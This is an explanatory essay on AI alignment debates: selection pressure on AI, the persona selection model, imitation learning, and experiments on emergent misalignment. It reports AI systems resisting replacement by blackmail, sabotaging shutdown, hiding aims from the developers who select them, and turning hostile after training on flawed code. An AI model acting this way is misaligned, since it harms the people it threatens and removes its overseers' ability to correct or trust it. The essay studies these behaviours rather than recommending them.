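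He then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour, intentional or not, that helps something spread at the expense of others. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without cubs is ready to mate sooner. These killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long, because its carriers would leave fewer young.

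In one of his AI examples, a company has two systems. One is easy to switch off, and the other has become so involved in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive, although it may be no better at its job. In another example, one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's AI has more options, and occasionally one of them will be profitable.

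No one in these examples sets out to make a selfish AI. If Hendrycks is right, careful developers can build unselfish systems and still lose the market to others. Software generations can also be much shorter than lion generations, so he expects the effects to build up quickly.

### Who selects, and for what

In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say the results of domestication depend entirely on what the breeders want. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any kind of selection, including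 dog breeding, but Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness follows only for *blind* selection, where nobody is choosing.

To explain why the difference matters, they use an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Each dimension of his "Darwinian spaces" is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of evolution. The dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether small changes in those features usually have small effects on success. Wild animals are close to the textbook case. Most computer viruses are further away because they copy themselves without mutating, so there are no new variants to select from.

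Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI differs from the textbook case. Animals mostly inherit their features from their parents, while AI developers borrow freely from competitors, so a model can inherit features from several companies' models. Engineers also make large changes at once, and may redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, people have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep.

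I doubt that the borrowing and the large changes matter much. They complicate AI's family tree, but a selfish trait that helped a product sell could spread even faster if competitors copied it. The argument depends on the last difference, that people do the selecting.

Hendrycks replies in an appendix that people who are nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company picks the AI that will win it the most business, he thinks we may as well call the choice natural selection, and on that view nearly all commercial AI development would count. The disagreement is then about whether companies can choose as freely as dog breeders do.

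### What competition rewards

Boudry and Friederich respond with two technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, so they advertise their safety records and investigate every accident, and regulators hold them to common standards. Pan Am's security failures came to light after the bombing of its flight over Lockerbie in 1988, and the expensive legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

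Nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents, although critics once predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some analysts think the rules have become too strict. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition can make a dangerous technology safer if customers prefer safety, regulators demand it and courts make companies pay for harm.

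This is good evidence against the claim that competition always erodes safety. But plane crashes and reactor accidents are obvious, and they are ruinous for the company responsible. In Hendrycks's examples, a business may be happy with an AI that is hard to replace or that quietly breaks rules on its behalf. The harm may fall on other people or come much later. For competition to improve safety as it did for airlines, someone has to notice the fault and be able to penalize the company for it.

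Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate. Engineers can study a short list of ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant. Regulators may not foresee every danger from an AI that can do almost anything. It might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, help a small group seize power, or take over computers for its own use. Still, Boudry and Friederich see no reason why having many uses should favour selfishness in particular, since such a system will have to pass many tests, all designed by people.

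The number of tests is less reassuring if they reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks tells a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing them in. People had meant the steak to reward rescues, but it also gave the dog a reason to endanger children, which nobody had bred it to do.

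### Opaque systems and fighting dogs

Boudry and Friederich argue that developers' selection need not be blind just because AI systems are opaque. They point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Even today, some plant breeders irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and keep the plants they like. Similarly, Belyaev's team could pick friendly foxes without knowing which genes made them friendly.

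However, breeding without understanding has also caused harm. Potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, and a breeder who checked only size and taste would not have known until someone fell ill. Selection without understanding works on traits the breeder can observe, but it doesn't protect against traits that the breeder never thought to check or that appear only later.

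Some breeders also want aggressive animals. Boudry and Friederich mention pit bulls, rottweilers and the American Bully XL, and warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". If an army selected AIs for their ability to kill, those AIs would be domesticated in the strict sense, because people would control which systems to keep and copy.

Fighting dogs show human control working as the owners intended. The danger to everyone else comes from the owners, and a well-trained dog may be worse than a disobedient one. Similarly, people could use AI systems that follow orders to wage a war or stage a coup. Human selection might make a takeover by AI less likely but do nothing to prevent people from using AI this way, or even make it easier for them.

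### A system that knows what the breeder wants

A young fox in Novosibirsk did not know that its reaction to a hand would decide whether it had offspring, but an AI might understand how its developers choose which systems to keep, and could scheme to be kept. Hendrycks argues that selecting against selfishness has limited effect on a system that understands its situation and can adapt its behaviour.

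Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with this understanding would try to subvert its own domestication. But they think it is close to circular to argue from this that AI will become selfish, because a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness from the selectors. They add that if natural selection were responsible, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. They had seen no convincing reason to expect that. Deception could still lead to a catastrophe in some other way, and they admit it would be little comfort to know that natural selection wasn't to blame.

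The charge of circularity seems right about where selfishness comes from. However, an AI could acquire unwanted aims through a flaw in its training, or seek power because of instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich say their paper does not cover. In either case, Hendrycks's point about deception still matters, because it concerns whether human selection could remove such aims.

Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate systems, and 100 of them have an aim that nobody wants. Ninety reveal it during the tests and ten conceal it. If the developers discard the 90, the share of systems with the bad aim falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But the ten that remain are all good at concealing it, and repeating the tests will not catch them. The developers need evidence that is hard for the systems to control. The foxes' stress hormones were evidence of this kind, and interpretability researchers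 are looking for similar evidence in AI systems.

The main weakness of the comparison with dogs and foxes is that no domesticated animal has been more intelligent than its breeder. Hendrycks quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Dogs show that selection can greatly reduce a conflict of aims when the selector is more intelligent. Breeders could judge a dog's temperament partly because the dog could not work out what they were looking for. Developers may still be able to select well among AI systems more intelligent than themselves, but animal breeding offers no example of this.

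### Feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went feral. They imagine systems that copy themselves without human supervision, vary from copy to copy, and compete for computing time and money. After many generations, blind selection would favour systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that someone will release such systems by mistake or set up this kind of competition on purpose. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off a jungle and having millions of robots fight there for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves.

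To go feral, an animal has to escape and then survive without human care. Several of Trut's tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, but they all came back, and she thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild. They depended on the institute for everything, and when it ran out of money in the late 1990s, the staff cut the herd from 700 to 100. House cats are more independent. Many roam freely and most choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. An escaped AI would need computers and electricity, and it could stay feral only if it could get them without people's consent or persuade someone to provide them.

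AIs that people no longer controlled might not evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems would plan their own improvements and design their successors, since they would have little reason to leave these to chance. They expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases, and they may be right. But planned evolution would be safer for people than blind evolution only if the AIs' plans were good for people. Dogs stay tame partly because humans still decide which dogs breed. If AIs decided which AIs to build next, people would have lost that control, even if every earlier generation had been obedient.

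## The assistant as a character learned from human text

AI developers start with a system that has already learned to continue almost anything people write, including arguments about right and wrong, whereas dog breeders started with a wolf's instincts and could not give the animal a language or an idea of good behaviour. If this training gives AI something close to human values, AI may not come into conflict with people as early humans did with other apes. Some researchers think an AI assistant is a character with broadly human traits, which developers select from the many characters the system could play. Others think the character is a performance by something that is not human-like at all.

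### From predicting words to predicting speakers

In pretraining, software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the software checks which one actually does. The network's average penalty over a text, called the *loss*, is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to that token given the tokens before it. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce L.

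If the text reads "The film was dull" and the network gives "dull" a probability of 0.5 after "The film was", its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

A network can predict text better if it infers who is writing. Imagine two film critics who write equally often. The sour one calls films "dull" 80% of the time and "lovely" 20% of the time, and the cheerful one does the reverse. If the network ignores the author, its best prediction is 50% for each word, which gives an average loss of 0.69. If it can infer from earlier paragraphs which critic is writing, it can use that critic's percentages and lower its average loss to 0.50. Because distinguishing the critics lowers the loss, the network can learn to do it without anyone labeling the reviews by author.

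Predicting most text requires more than this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

A *persona* is a character that a network has learned to portray from text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their values stay the same.

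### One assistant out of many characters

A base model, which is a network that has only been through pretraining, can already play an assistant to some extent. Developers write the start of a dialogue, including a user's question, and the network continues it with a reply. One early team put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the question, so that another helpful answer became the most likely continuation. Post-training adjusts the network itself so that it gives such answers by default.

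Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call their account of this process the *persona selection model*. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users of the finished product mostly interact with this character, and its traits explain most of what the product does. The network is more like the author of a story. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network but think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader does with Linda and David.

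*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as shifting weight towards the assistant without removing the other characters the model learned from human text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the related worry that the assistant is a patchwork of many people's traits, some of which its developers never wanted.

In a strict version of the theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and the network updates on it roughly according to Bayes' rule:

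P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

For instance, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, its output also gave the number of US states as 38. Suppose, for illustration, that the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a modern speaker and 1% to it being a 19th-century speaker. The 19th-century speaker uses an archaic bird name 90% of the time, and the modern one 1% of the time. After one archaic name, the probability of the 19th-century speaker rises to 48%, and after two, to 99%. That speaker would also give an outdated number of states.

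The same reasoning could explain why a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. But Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong, because post-training also teaches networks some new things.

### Evidence that the character is human-like

AI assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. When someone asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play got worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language, so they think the network is predicting what a person would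 say in the Assistant's place.

Some of the characters come from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. No company trains an assistant to want this, but it is a standard example in stories about AI takeover.

All this shows where the assistant's words come from, but a model that played the assistant while hiding other aims would use the same words. Evidence about generalisation is harder to dismiss. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, so what it had learned about the character changed how it played the part.

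Interpretability research also suggests that the assistant is a character learned from human text. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside networks that appear when people in a text are sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. If they artificially strengthen one of these patterns while the assistant is answering, the assistant shows that trait. Another team found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how assistant-like a character is. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mainly be finding evidence that supports the theory.

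AI assistants also do things no person would. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited ability, much as an author who believes water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be explained as the network portraying a human-like character badly.

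*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the influence of human characters more directly by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by switching to subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the chats with insults.

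Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence. In another set of stories, helpful people started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive people started talking about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful people's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive people's about 10%.

This result supports the idea that an assistant takes on traits from people in its training text, but it doesn't fully fit the persona selection model. The stories contained no AI and no information about who the Assistant was, and an interest in bees isn't an obvious part of any familiar personality. The effect was also much weaker when the researchers mixed such stories into text more like ordinary pretraining data, so it may be small in a commercial model.

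### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a language model learns to predict people, but deny that this makes it like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page of their book's supplement, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn to keep her sober.

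Yudkowsky and Soares expect an even bigger gap between an AI and its characters. People can predict an angry friend partly by letting themselves feel a little angry. This works because all human brains have the same basic structure. A network starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't use itself as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the friendly assistant is a mask over something unknown. They suggest that an AI trained only on the kindest things people have ever said might move people to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

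Drunkenness suits their argument because, unlike kindness, it would ruin the actress's concentration. An actress could be kind herself and still predict both kind and cruel people well, so training for prediction gives her no reason to lose or acquire kindness. Marks and colleagues could accept this about the network as a predictor, since they too distinguish it from its characters. The dispute is about what happens once developers have the network play one character nearly all the time and let that character operate computers. An actress who drives exactly as a drunk would will crash the car, even if she is sober. We need to know whether she has plans of her own for which she would drop the role.

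Marks and colleagues leave this question open and describe a range of possible answers. At one extreme, the network is a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, which plays the Assistant for its own alien purposes and could stop at any time. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

An intermediate possibility is that the network contains a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers then train the system to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In that second case, the system would be deceiving people even though neither character lied, and someone who checked only whether the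 characters were honest would find nothing wrong.

Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect little or no independent agency in the network. Training tends to reuse what is already there, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms and wings, and a network that can simulate people already has a flexible way to pursue goals. But they acknowledge that much longer post-training could create something new. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, though they did not measure this.

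### What could separate the two views

If the character explains nearly all of an AI's behaviour, an AI that misbehaves should do so from familiar motives, something like ambition or resentment. The network should represent these traits much as it represents them in human characters, and the behaviour should change when the character does. If the character is a mask for other aims, some of those aims should stay the same whichever character the network is playing. They should affect behaviour most when the system gets options that no person in its training text had.

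Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's task, with heads meaning a probability puzzle about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

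The result is surprising because the bias appeared in the user's message, where the Assistant wasn't speaking. Perhaps the network has preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect other text too. A follow-up could give the model a character with the opposite tastes and repeat the coin flip. If the bias reversed, it would probably belong to the character. If it stayed the same, it would have some other source, though that might only be a residue of the Assistant. Either way, most people would also prefer dice puzzles to mass poisoning.

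Some evidence also counts against a constant hidden agent. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are mainly concerned with far more capable systems, and that a capable system with hidden aims would have good reason to conceal them. The lack of visible hidden aims today is therefore only weak evidence against their view. A stable aim that appeared under many different characters, and that nobody could trace to human text or the training tasks, would be strong evidence for it.

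### Carlsmith's position

Carlsmith is between the two camps. He thinks human concepts are available to shape an AI's motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he observes that when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or surviving.

Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that AI motives are strange underneath. OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied scheming in AI models. One model filled its reasoning with phrases like "they parted disclaim marinade" while considering whether to cheat. Carlsmith finds this creepy, but isn't sure what it means.

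To illustrate his view that strangeness need not lead to catastrophe, he imagines a "shmonest" person, who refuses to lie but defines lying slightly differently than we do. We would disagree with them about some cases, but they might be perfectly safe to live with. Similarly, an AI could have odd ideas about what a good world looks like and still refuse to resist shutdown, just as an honest person refuses to lie even to prevent five later lies. The argument's weak point is that an AI with long-term goals might search for a plan its rules happen not to forbid, and a thorough search could find the cases where shmonesty and honesty differ.

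A human-like mind would bring its own problems, because people don't usually let others switch them off or rewrite their values. People also write a great deal about wanting to live. *Story Imprinting* describes an earlier study that looked for the training documents behind a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. As Zador and LeCun pointed out, AI never evolved a survival instinct. But the people who wrote its training text did, and a model can learn from their writing how something that wants to live behaves.

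Carlsmith notes that an AI's situation would be terrible for a human, and that some safety measures companies may want to use on AI would be wrong to use on a person. A human-like character might react as a person would. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant regards its work as forced labour, the network may portray it as resentful, and the Assistant might sabotage its developer. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

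### Knowing, portraying and being moved by values

People who say that AI learns our values from our writing may mean that it knows what people value, that it can portray someone with those values, or that those values affect its choices when nobody has scripted the answer and another aim conflicts with them. The third meaning doesn't require the AI to have feelings.

There is strong evidence that language models learn what people care about. A network that couldn't distinguish what people consider cruel would predict their reactions poorly and have a higher loss. This knowledge seems to come from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained models. But the knowledge is as useful for manipulating people as for helping them.

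AI assistants usually portray good values too, often in situations that differ from their training. But the portrayal depends on the role, and a network trained on so much human text can portray bad characters as well as good ones. In *Story Imprinting*, trained models instructed to be dismissive adopted the dismissive characters' habit instead of the helpful characters' habit. Long emotional conversations can also push a model away from its usual assistant character.

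There is also some evidence, though less, that human values influence what AI chooses. Another *Story Imprinting* experiment used stories about people who gave good help with spreadsheets and never said how they felt about the work. Only the narrator's descriptions of their body language suggested whether they liked it. Researchers then asked the trained assistant to choose between working on a spreadsheet and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about people who liked spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after stories about people who disliked them. The assistant had picked up the characters' unspoken attitude and chosen accordingly, although it had nothing at stake in the choice.

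*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reviews work that found internal patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overlap with the patterns for characters in stories. Strengthening or weakening the emotion patterns changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that these patterns may instead track types of situation that people describe in emotional language.

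On either reading, something the network learned from human text affects what it does. But none of these experiments offered a system a large gain in power for abandoning its values. While people can still correct an AI, it is enough for it to know human values and act as if it holds them. Once people can't, those values would have to motivate the AI, and outweigh its other motives, to remove the conflict of aims.

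### Would a faithful imitator wipe people out?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives an argument for safety that doesn't depend on what happens inside the AI. It considers an AI trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An advanced imitator would imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't take control and let everyone die.

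The first step is weak, because nobody has ever had the ability to take total control, and some people would surely use it if they did. The second step is much stronger, since hardly anyone wants all of humanity, including their own family, dead. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt extinction than displacement. A perfect imitation of an ambitious dictator would want people alive to rule over, but those people would still have lost control of their future.

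Other objections are about a part of the imitator that isn't itself imitating anyone. Yudkowsky argued that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions serve a goal, and that control over the world would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part making these decisions has only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, so it has no reason to expect that it can affect anything else.

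They also consider a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that training will not change it, and pursues its own aims afterwards. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. That takes no intelligence, they say, so training would tend to replace the planner with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

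The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that an imitator might take itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and act out the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human author knows how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of the author would produce a story, not a working plan. This seems right about world takeover, but a system with access to real computers could do a lot of damage with a plan an ordinary author could write.

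Cohen and Hutter make their claim only about imitators, and they think some other kinds of AI are dangerous. Current assistants are only partly imitators, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Developers commonly penalise such a system for behaving differently from the base model. For a system that always takes a particular action, the standard penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the base model gives that action. If the base model put the probability of a decent person taking the action at zero, the penalty would be infinite. But a good predictor rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero in an unfamiliar situation. If it assigns one in a thousand, the penalty is only 6.9, and a big enough reward will outweigh it.

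*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Russell and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the base model is a predictor that weighs possibilities in this way. Imitation therefore provides less and less safety as companies train systems to succeed at tasks by whatever method scores well, including methods no person has used.

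## Three experiments on what models take from human text

A network trained on human text learns to portray villains as well as helpful assistants. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well developers can keep models from acting like villains. In one, a chatbot that researchers had trained to write unsafe code became hostile on unrelated subjects. In another, AI agents that faced replacement tried to blackmail the person responsible. In the latest, researchers changed how the pretraining text portrays AI and measured how the resulting models behaved.

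### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with computer programs, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The users in the examples had not asked for flaws, and the assistant did not warn them. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. Its reply to a request for three philosophical thoughts included "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

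To check whether any extra training on code would have had this effect, the researchers trained other copies on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither produced the hostility. The teaching version is the more informative control, because the assistant still wrote flawed code and only the request was different. The persona selection model can explain this. Marks and colleagues point out that someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one on request is just following instructions.

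The teaching control was less reassuring than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training, but added cues from the training examples to their questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With these cues, the model gave hostile answers again, so the teaching requests had confined the bad behaviour to certain situations without preventing it.

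They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tried only ordinary questions would have approved this model. Further training on good behaviour didn't reliably solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It behaved well in ordinary conversation, but still gave misaligned answers when they asked it to format its reply as code.

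### The villain inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network, to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million separate patterns, called features, which people can often interpret. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they strengthened them in ordinary GPT-4o and weakened them in the misaligned versions.

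The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the hostile models behave better. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so some of the apparent malice may be closer to tasteless humor.

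Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening such a character lowers the loss by making the flawed answers in the training set more probable. This strengthens the character's other habits too. They also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. The reward was only a number, with no villainous text to copy, yet the model became broadly misaligned, and references to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its reasoning. This suggests that the character already existed in the network.

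*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by blocking a small group of persona patterns throughout the harmful training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to the original model, which had no harmful training, made it misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated what kind of text such characters come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features in four models that anyone can download. They found descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and many mocking opinion pieces. Companies have not published the text they trained these models on, so the search can only indicate the kind of document that may have taught the models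 about villains.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on human documents of this kind, after removing web clutter and adding a suitable question to each. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and many answers became incoherent. The effect was clearer when they had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on these raised the rate to 10.4% in one model, which remained mostly coherent. When the new questions and answers were inspired by randomly chosen documents, the rate was 4.0%.

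Some further training on text about villains is not enough to turn an assistant into one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the character in pretraining and learn to play it as the assistant in fine-tuning. They don't know whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written style made the difference. Training a model on harmful answers written by people could help settle this.

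### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more often in larger ones. Models usually learned the intended task before they became hostile, so the researchers could usually avoid the problem by stopping training early. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found worse behaviour after insecure-code training in all four large models it tested, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, though. When Vetter and colleagues trained models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time.

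Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, and these percentages depend partly on how the grading is done. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, graded one set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently instant cure for the hostility was mostly a side effect of differences in the length of the training answers.

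Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists the intent that the examples imply and properties of the training process as possible explanations besides a harmful character. Fine-tuning may also wear away a model's safety training, but that can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training became about as misaligned as the standard version. The character theory has the best support in the models that researchers have looked inside, where they can increase or reduce the hostility by changing features that also respond to villains in human writing.

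### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published Anthropic's blackmail study, which tested models from several developers. Nobody had trained these models to do anything harmful. In the best-known test, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that the company is about to replace it and that the person responsible is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

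Instrumental reasoning is one explanation. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to stay switched on, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does. But *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that some models blackmailed the person even when the replacement would have the same goals. A robot whose only goal is for people to have coffee shouldn't object to another robot that will fetch it just as well. A wish to survive for its own sake would explain the blackmail better, and human writing is full of characters with that wish.

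*Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* also mentions that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. The paper takes this as evidence against the instrumental explanation, because a system's goals should not depend on whether it is in a test. But the finding doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, since a system that thinks strategically might behave well in a test and blackmail only when it believes the situation is real. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test.

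Anthropic's explanation relies more on stories. In the technical article *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned to expect in pretraining. They think it treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

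Kutasov and colleagues tested this in two ways. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, so it seems that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. They also trained a base model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, then turned it into an assistant. It misbehaved significantly less, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

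The success of the stories doesn't prove that other stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The effect of the name is better evidence that they did. Neither result rules out instrumental reasoning, because a model acting as a fictional character can still reason about how to get what the character wants. If a model plans competently and acts on a villain's motives, its blackmail does the victim just as much harm even if those motives came from a novel.

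The set-up could also explain the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues argue that apparent self-preservation may come from a real goal, but also from role-play, unclear instructions or a tendency to finish the task. They cite another study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A later investigation found that much of this behaviour was due to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. A test that threatens a model and gives it a compromising secret is a poor guide to how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail someone.

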